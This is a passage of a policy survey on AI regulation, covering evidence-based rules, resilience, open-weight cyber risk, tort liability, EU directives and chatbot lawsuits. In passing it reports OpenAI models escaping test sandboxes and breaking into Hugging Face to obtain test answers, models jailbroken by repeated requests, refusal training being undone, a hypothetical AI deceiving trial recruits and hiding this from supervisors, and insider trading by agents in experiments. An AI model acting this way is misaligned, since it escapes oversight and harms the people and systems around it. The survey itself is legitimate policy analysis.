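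Chayes and her colleagues want rules that produce more evidence where it is incomplete. The rules would require developers to publish how they obtain their data, secure their models and test them before release. They would also protect employees who report dangers and outside researchers who test models in good faith. The researchers need protection because companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so someone who finds a fault may lose their account or face a lawsuit. After release, an authority would collect reports of harm, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. The law California passed a few months later follows much of this advice.

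Chayes and her colleagues count simulations, attempts to break a model's safeguards and the history of other industries as evidence, so governments would not have to wait for victims before acting. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. Between their draft of March 2025 and the final version, they saw stronger signs that models could help novices make biological weapons, including an OpenAI model that outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

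That summer Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan and the three Californian leaders, made a similar case in *Science*. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) argues that evidence should guide policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. In an earlier article, 17 of the same researchers were blunter about restrictions, writing that the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal policy".

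They did not specify how high the standard should be. Suppose a trial found that students with a chatbot completed 30% of the steps needed to grow a dangerous virus, while students with a search engine completed 20%. Some people would call that a reason to restrict the chatbot, and others would say that both groups failed. Unless somebody sets the standard before the trial, people can defend either answer as evidence-based.

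### Stronger defences instead of limits

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the second view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Hospitals and courts will also need years to adopt what laboratories can already demonstrate, so Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have time to notice mistakes and correct them.

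Narayanan and Kapoor would object to limits on models even if there were better evidence of harm. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password. A marketer and a criminal may ask a model for the same persuasive email, so the request can't be used to tell them apart. A mail filter or a second login check is better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limits on who may build powerful models leave everyone dependent on a few companies, and become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They would put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

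Resilience works better against some dangers than others. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but a pandemic can't be undone, and governments have often been unwilling to pay for defences against one. The slowness of institutions to adopt new models can also hold back defenders more than attackers. A criminal can use a new model without retraining staff or signing a procurement contract, while the hospital he attacks may need to do both before it can defend itself.

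In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with some of their opponents, the forecasters behind a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. All of them supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and wanted governments to watch for secret, rapid AI self-improvement inside laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a sufficiently strong general AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon, but they didn't expect that to happen. Their case against limits depends partly on this forecast, so people who expect such systems in the next year or two have less reason to accept their argument.

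### LeCun's leaky sandboxes

Yann LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about the incidents in which models broke out of their tests. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he says in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview by Forlini (2026). He calls the test environments, or sandboxes, "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable", and he thinks many AI laboratories do not understand computer security.

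People who are more worried than he is agree with much of this. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had just named poor security as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. But the claim that the agents did what they had been asked is only loosely true. OpenAI wanted its models to do well on a test, and presumably nobody asked them to break into Hugging Face for the answers. A better sandbox would have contained them, but it would not have made them less likely to try to steal the answers.

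LeCun could reply that engineers put guards on dangerous machines without worrying about what the machines want. That is sensible for a model in a sandbox. It helps less once a customer gives the model passwords and an internet connection, because the model needs that access to do its job and so can't be isolated.

LeCun's diagnosis also leaves open whether there should be a law. Most food poisoning is preventable too, and cities still inspect restaurants. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* share his dislike of panic but think the incidents call for tighter oversight.

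### What companies don't write down

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that a high standard of proof delays action and makes the proof harder to get. Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, and they choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

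A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Even if each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been about 39% (0.9⁹).

The three researchers compare calls for evidence-based AI policy to the tactics of the tobacco and oil industries, which spent decades demanding more research to delay regulation. The comparison proves little on its own, since people also ask for evidence when a danger is imaginary. The three also make a more specific complaint about conflicts of interest: five of the 17 researchers who asked for a high evidentiary standard had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. A later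 note on the article acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their models, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules help governments gather evidence. They list 15 process goals, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, whistleblower protection and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 and the United States met one, by having a government AI institute.

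The best part of Casper and colleagues' argument is that nobody creates some kinds of evidence unless the law requires it. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that if an engineer notices a fault and emails his supervisor, the email may later help someone who sues the company. A prudent company may therefore prefer not to look very hard for dangers. If the law makes every developer assess and record risks, and a court can compare one company's records with its competitors', thin records become embarrassing too.

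Companies might respond with long documents from which lawyers have removed any useful information, though outside assessments would make that harder. Process rules also vary widely in how much work they require. Registering a model takes an afternoon, but an independent assessment could take a start-up months, and a developer that has published its model's weights can't fully monitor how people use them. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. That is true, but it doesn't reduce the work for start-ups.

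### How far the two sides agree

The two sides nearly agree on disclosure. The California report recommends outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are on the list of 15, and Narayanan and Kapoor support most of the same measures. Casper and colleagues even thank Bommasani for discussions. Their criticism applies more directly to Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom they also quote. He would keep to existing regulation until researchers understand the risks that AI adds to those of other computer systems. New disclosure requirements would presumably have to wait too, although they might be the quickest way to learn about those risks.

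They still differ on urgency and on whom they trust to judge the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving a leading role to one of the field's main research conferences. *Science* readers might welcome this, but Casper and colleagues would probably be wary, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at that conference in 2023.

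Voluntary arrangements are also fragile. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release when their developers let it. According to Reuters, the Trump administration for a time blocked American laboratories from giving AISI early access, and lifted the block only in October 2026. During the block, AISI could not gather evidence by testing those laboratories' models before release.

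### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Open-weight models are the hardest test for both views, because a government that waits for evidence about them cannot reverse a release if the evidence turns out badly. The usual measure of what such a model changes is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and others, sets out a procedure for assessing a model's risks. The assessor describes a threat, then works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences work against it, before looking for evidence of what the model adds. Finally, the assessor asks how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the assessment.

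An experiment from October 2026 shows how researchers might gather evidence about a model's risks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes before they reach users' computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model identified the flaw each fix addressed and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Someone who only loaded a malicious web page could have lost files and saved passwords.

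Attackers knew about the gap between publishing a fix and installing it long before GLM-5.3, and skilled ones could already exploit it. The marginal risk is that many more people can now do so. Mozilla could deliver its fixes sooner after publishing them, but a hospital that updates its software twice a year would stay exposed for months, no matter how quickly the software company delivered fixes. This complicates a policy of resilience, because repairing more software also means publishing more fixes for attackers to study.

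The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose criminals with existing tools do $500 million of damage a year, and each new open model adds $60 million. If every developer compares its model with whatever is already available, each finds only a modest increase, but after eight releases the annual damage has nearly doubled to $980 million. A fixed baseline would capture this cumulative increase. The California report more or less uses one when it considers whether models add to the risks of earlier technologies such as search engines.

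### What openness is good for, and why it is permanent

Open weights have substantial benefits, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes fairly. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. It can also adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

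Supporters add that defenders need open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models, and its head, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals. Nvidia also has a financial interest in open models, because people who run their own models need chips. It was among the large companies that urged American policymakers in July 2026 not to ban open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

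Nobody can recall published weights, and a developer's filters and account bans don't reach other people's copies. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo such training easily. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

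In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so an independent test would be more persuasive. They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

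### How far open models trail

Open models are months behind closed ones. If they stayed many years behind, the dispute would matter much less, because defenders would have plenty of time to prepare. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated for the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model at hacking, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Other estimates are similar, including two of general ability in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and another in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

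| Source | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The tests differ, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap in hacking widened after July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives AISI's figure some outside support. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a closed model four months older. But nobody was defending AISI's simulated networks, so a model that did well there might do worse against a company with a good security team.

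Price matters as well as ability. A long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. At the developers' listed prices, it would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Restricting closed American models gains about half a year and no more, unless somebody restrains open models too. That time can be useful. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which an American ban on publishing weights would not bind. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly treat this as support for their doubts about limits, though those who favour limits can treat it as a reason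 to negotiate with China.

### Moonshot's trimmed model

A developer can also try to leave dangerous abilities out of an open model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

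Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check these figures when they were published, because the company released the weights later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has since reported an independent test of the finished model. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before. AISI did not find that the removal had failed, since the model might have done even better without it, but the model kept plenty of capability that an attacker could use.

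Removing dangerous knowledge may work better for biology than for hacking. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and others filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data, and the model then resisted much further training meant to restore the knowledge. It could still use such knowledge when someone supplied it in a request. Knowledge of hacking is harder to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming, which most of Moonshot's customers want.

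Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring the effect and publishing a disappointing number. No general rule required this, and a competitor that found a smaller effect could have withheld its result, which is the problem Casper and colleagues describe.

### What would change their minds

There is still little evidence of actual harm. Polls in June and September 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is evidence against the idea that better models immediately cause a wave of crime against individuals, but it shows little else, because the second poll came only weeks after GLM-5.3's release and a poll of adults can miss attacks on companies. Polls also miss small changes. If each had asked 2,000 people and 10% had reported an incident, the margin of error on the difference would be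 nearly two percentage points, so a rise to 11%, or more than two million extra victims, could easily go unnoticed.

Bommasani and the Californian group should move towards restrictions if incident reports or controlled trials showed that a model let many more people do serious damage than earlier tools had. They would strengthen their case by saying in advance how large an increase would justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor would need different evidence, since they already accept that models can help criminals. Resilience would look like a much weaker alternative to limits if organisations that updated their software promptly and checked every login suffered almost as much as careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that companies will take decades to hand important decisions to AI systems would also look weaker if companies did so quickly.

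An escape from a sandbox that independent security engineers had inspected and judged sound would count against LeCun's explanation. If laboratories rebuilt their sandboxes properly and the escapes stopped for several years while models improved, his critics should give his explanation more weight. Either finding requires companies to report escapes, including the embarrassing ones.

Casper and colleagues would have reason to reconsider if several years of compulsory records revealed little that companies had not already published, or if small developers gave up because of the paperwork. On open weights, investigations of real attacks would provide the most useful evidence. If most of the attackers had used open models and could not have carried out their attacks without them, it would be hard to keep calling the marginal risk small. If they had mostly used stolen accounts on closed models,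 restricting open ones would do little to stop them.

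## The case for relying on liability and existing law

A person hurt by a chatbot can already sue, without waiting for researchers to agree on how much evidence would justify restricting a model. American courts would decide most such claims under tort law, the rules on when people must compensate others for harm. Judges developed these rules case by case, and the rules apply to new technologies automatically. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that tort law should be the main way to control the risks of frontier AI.

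Developers put strangers at risk and keep the profits. Weil thinks that if developers had to pay for the harm, they would look for the cheapest ways to prevent it, and would do this better than any official because they know their own models best. A regulator can order companies to use existing safety methods, but a company that expects to pay for every accident also has a reason to invent new ones, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Juries also have an advantage over regulators because they decide after a system has failed and can see how.

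In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung add that companies would find it harder to win over courts in 50 states than a single agency. But the three would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

### Three grounds for a claim

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Its best-known definition comes from an American judge, Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide who should pay for a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

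B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a monitoring system that would remove a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss. P × L is $50 million, which exceeds B, so leaving the system out is negligent. If the system would reduce the chance only from 1% to 0.7%, it would save $15 million on average, less than it costs, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

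Juries rarely do this calculation. California's standard instructions tell them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. A company can't escape liability by showing that its competitors were just as careless. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs had them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry legal weight, because courts can treat them as evidence of what is reasonable.

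Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger. The developer in the example above would buy the $20 million system under either negligence or strict liability. The two rules differ on the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. If a careful developer still has a 0.2% chance of causing a $5 billion loss, its expected liability for that risk is zero under negligence and $10 million under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives it a reason to delay the release or do more research.

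Weil thinks negligence law cannot deal with failures that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because no court can name a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. An American court has ruled that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpreventable, probably because a jury would ask why it had released the model. He seems right that courts can treat a release as negligent, but the victim still gets nothing if a jury finds the release reasonable.

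Product liability applies to businesses that sell products with defects in their manufacture, design or warnings. It is strict in some respects and close to negligence in others. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes state laws that would classify AI models as products. Even under such laws, product liability would not cover models that a company has not sold or distributed. At least one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so Hugging Face would probably have to prove negligence if it sued.

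### Losses too large to pay

Liability works badly when the loss is greater than everything the company owns. A 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected cost of $1 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion, so its own expected cost is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $300 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $1 billion in expected losses.

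Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability is a worse rule than negligence here. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of disaster, while better ones cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% chance. Under strict liability, spending the extra $40 million saves the developer only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion), so it will keep the basic measures. Under negligence, the better measures may count as reasonable care and free it from liability. That would save it $50 million (1% of $5 billion), which is more than the extra $40 million they cost.

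However, negligence liability has the same weakness when precautions cost more. The developer in this example could spend $200 million to reduce the chance to 0.1%, which would save society another $800 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability would encourage this too, but a company that considers only its own money won't spend an extra $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

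### Paying for near misses

Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter, to charge companies for the risk of a catastrophe while they can still pay. Suppose an AI system that runs a drug trial has trouble recruiting patients, so it deceives people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying such a deceptive system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000.

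This would require large changes in American law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil acknowledges in his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that no court has based punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen. The awards in his example are also 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Legislators could remove the first two obstacles, but probably not the constitutional limit.

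The jury would also have to estimate the risk, and choosing 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the damages from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risks before they have seen the system fail. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but the company's damages would still depend on a guess.

A more serious problem is that the method depends on near misses. If only one in ten dangerous systems failed in a small way first, developers would on average pay for a tenth of the risk. Weil concedes this, and also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small, embarrassing failures without making the large ones less likely. He would therefore make the damages depend on how closely the small failures are connected to the large ones.

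Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money instead. This would involve a cautious outsider and make the company pay for risk from the first day. The insurer would in effect approve releases, and Weil admits that the scheme is partly regulation. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, presumably because a company has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't have to pay for.

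The amount insurers can pay is also limited. If the $100 billion company above bought $50 billion of cover, victims of a $1 trillion disaster could collect at most $150 billion. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this problem for nuclear power by requiring operators to buy insurance and capping what they owe beyond it. Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because it would protect companies from the losses he most wants them to fear.

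### Who gets the benefits

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers would pay for the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit. A model that finds security holes might help criminals do $300 million of damage and help defenders prevent $500 million, while earning its developer $100 million in fees. Releasing it would help society, but under strict liability the developer would lose $200 million and so would not release it. A developer that gives its weights away may earn no fees. Under negligence, a court can take into account the damage that defenders prevented.

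Weil would instead have the government pay for the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. This is the textbook solution, but it depends on officials being able to tell which models deserve the money. Weil distrusts regulators because they understand frontier models less well than developers do, and officials awarding the grants would have the same disadvantage.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. OpenAI, by contrast, supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited their liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill covered events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It would have protected developers from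 lawsuits if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that was merely negligent could avoid liability.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees. In return, victims could not sue certified developers over customers' misuse. This is more defensible than granting protection in exchange for publishing reports, but victims would depend entirely on how strict the certifiers were.

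### Proving what caused the harm

Under any of these rules, a victim has to show that the model caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim of bank password theft may never learn that the thief used AI. If a small company adapts a large company's model and a third company builds the adapted model into a product, each can blame the others.

In a negligence claim, the victim must also connect the injury to the careless act. Suppose a developer skips a month of testing, and its chatbot then gives advice that injures someone. The victim has to show that the tests would probably have exposed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it or held back the release. An expert witness might point to the faulty line of code in ordinary software, but a deep learning model has no such line, and the expert may not be able to explain why the model gave that answer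 or tell whether more testing would have exposed the fault.

Ramakrishnan thinks lawyers exaggerate this problem. Courts decide cases about careless drivers without examining their brains, and they can likewise judge a developer by its policies, test records and accident rates. Judges have also relaxed the rules when requiring strict proof would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. In a 1998 case about an overdose of a prescribed drug, a federal court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. For the worst failures, such as a chatbot urging a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would go further and let the jury infer from the failure alone that the developer was careless.

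But lenient judges can't supply missing records. A company that hosts its own model can log what people do with it, and those logs may prove a victim's case, but nobody has such logs for an open-weight model on a criminal's computer. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to release models in the way they can control least. It also discourages them from testing for dangers, as Casper and colleagues warned, because the results may help somebody sue. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law at length, but he considers this effect so damaging that he concludes AI also urgently needs regulation before harm occurs.

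### Europe's two directives

The European Union has made these cases easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes several changes:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product. Free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business does not.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence if the victim has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
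- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company then has to disprove it.
- Companies are also liable for defects that appear after the sale through updates, or through the system's own learning, while the product is under their control.
- Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm and for lost data, as well as for physical injury and damaged property.

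A family whose child was harmed by a chatbot would benefit from nearly all of these changes. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. In most countries, a company being sued can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of deep learning models may find this defence unusually useful, because scientists often can't predict what a model will do.

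The directive would not help a job applicant whom the hiring tool Sift had unfairly rejected, because a lost job is neither an injury nor damaged property. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let her ask a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If she proved that a company was at fault, the court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's decision. The Commission gave up on the proposal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Although only the first directive became law, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats both as evidence that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for victims to obtain proof.

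### The chatbot lawsuits

The first major American case about a chatbot ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and ruled that the chatbot was a product. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view that no higher court has reviewed.

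Most of the attention has since moved to OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a model one day before Google's. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and that Raine had shown signs of mental illness before he used ChatGPT. Both sides are arguing about reasonable care and causation, much as they would in a case about a drug or a car.

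Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming its products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had filed a similar case in June, so courts in nine states may now consider many of the same questions. A California court is handling many of the private cases together. No jury seems to have decided any of them yet.

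Other cases test how far a developer's responsibility extends. A woman has sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI wants the case dismissed, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a California case, parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The link between ChatGPT's advice and the death may be easier to prove in that case because it doesn't involve another person's crime.

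These suits support Weil's claim that people can often trace harm from AI to a particular system. They also show how slow courts are. The model in the Raine case came out in May 2024, and OpenAI has released many others since. Settlements pay victims sooner but leave other developers unsure what the law requires.

### Agents that obey the law

Damages come after the harm and influence the people who build a model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) examines how to act earlier by designing AI systems that follow the law themselves. An AI agent would obey the laws that would bind a person doing the same work, even where those laws don't formally apply to software. An agent that advertises a product would not lie about it, and one that trades shares would not use inside information, which some models have done in experiments. Developers could train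 models on legal texts, reward lawful behaviour, let agents look up the rules before acting, and test the agents in simulated jobs.

Training AI agents to obey the law would help most where liability is weakest. A company can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, but an agent that refuses to commit crimes might not cause one. The training would also help with a gap that Ramakrishnan describes. If a company's AI sales agent cheats a customer, negligence law seldom covers a purely financial loss, and fraud usually requires an intention that a court may not find in software. He would make developers take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or civil wrong if a person did it. Training an agent to obey the law would be an obvious way to meet that duty. Kolt and colleagues want to keep liability as well, because victims will still need compensation when the training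 fails.

Instructing models to obey the law does not always work. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's published instructions for its models already require them to comply with applicable laws. Two of the company's models nevertheless broke into Hugging Face, which would be illegal if a person did it.

Many laws are also vague. A driver must take "reasonable care", and American copyright law allows "fair use" of other people's work. Kolt and colleagues suggest teaching agents the methods judges use, such as comparing a new case with earlier ones or asking what a law was meant to achieve. But judges who use different methods reach different answers. A developer that chose one method for its agents would be deciding what the law means in millions of transactions, and nobody could appeal. Agents could instead ask a person when they are unsure, though an agent that asked too often would not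 be very useful.

Laws also conflict. Suppose an American company tells its agent, which runs on a server in Ireland, to build a face database by collecting people's photographs from across the internet. EU law forbids this, but many American states allow it. The agent could follow the law of the place where it runs, where its user is or where the people in the photographs live. If it always followed the strictest law, one country could decide what agents do everywhere, even a country that makes it a crime to criticise its government. Kolt and colleagues propose that agents follow laws from legitimate institutions, but someone has to judge which institutions are legitimate. The proposal is most convincing for acts that nearly every country forbids, such as theft, fraud and breaking into computers, which include much of what people fear from AI agents.

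## Which harms warrant legal rules

Existing law already covers some of the harms that AI causes, but people disagree about which of them need new rules. A law against all of them would be absurd. A chatbot that recommends a dull film wastes somebody's evening, and no parliament needs to debate it. Supporters of each position therefore pick out certain harms, usually without saying how they chose. Their arguments rely on six tests:

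- **Severity:** how much each victim loses, and how many victims there are.
- **Probability:** how likely the harm is, or how often it already happens.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the harm or make up for it with money.
- **Consent and self-protection:** whether the victims agreed to the risk or could have avoided it.
- **Existing law:** whether victims can already get help, in practice as well as on paper.
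- **Effectiveness:** whether a new rule would reduce the harm, and what benefits it would sacrifice.

Severity, probability and effectiveness together determine whether a harm is unnecessary. But an unnecessary harm does not always need a new law, because people choose some risks, as skiers do, and already have remedies for other harms, such as a refund for a faulty kettle.

People who want bans care most about how severe a harm is and whether it can be reversed, so they consider even a small chance of permanently losing human control too high. Supporters of approval before release worry about the same disasters but give more weight to probability, because they want each model tested and expect many to pass.

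Researchers who begin with present harms do not need to show that the harms are probable, and they care a great deal about consent. Brian Russell, for example, was falsely accused of fraud by a program he had not chosen and could not have avoided. Among those who want evidence first, Chayes and her colleagues want better evidence of probability before governments restrict models, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that restrictions would work. Weil and others who favour liability would rather extend existing law than replace it.

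### Three harms compared

| Test | Sexual deepfakes | Biased hiring tools | AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious for each victim, but little threat to society as a whole | A lost job, possibly at many employers at once | Many deaths, if a hospital or power grid fails |
| Probability | Already common | Studies have found bias, but nobody knows how many jobs it costs | Attacks are frequent, but the chance of a disaster is unknown |
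| Reversibility | Low, because copies keep circulating | Partial: money can replace wages if the applicant finds out | Partial: engineers can restore systems, but not lives or stolen secrets |
| Consent and self-protection | None | Very little, since refusing the tool may mean giving up the job | Operators can protect themselves; their patients and customers can't |
| Existing law | Criminal law reaches some makers, and an EU ban now reaches the apps | Discrimination law applies, but applicants rarely see the evidence | Hacking is a crime, but many attackers are abroad or anonymous |
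| Effectiveness | Probably good against popular apps, poor against altered open-weight models | Promising for notice and records, doubtful for human oversight | Good for rules on operators, uncertain for rules on models |

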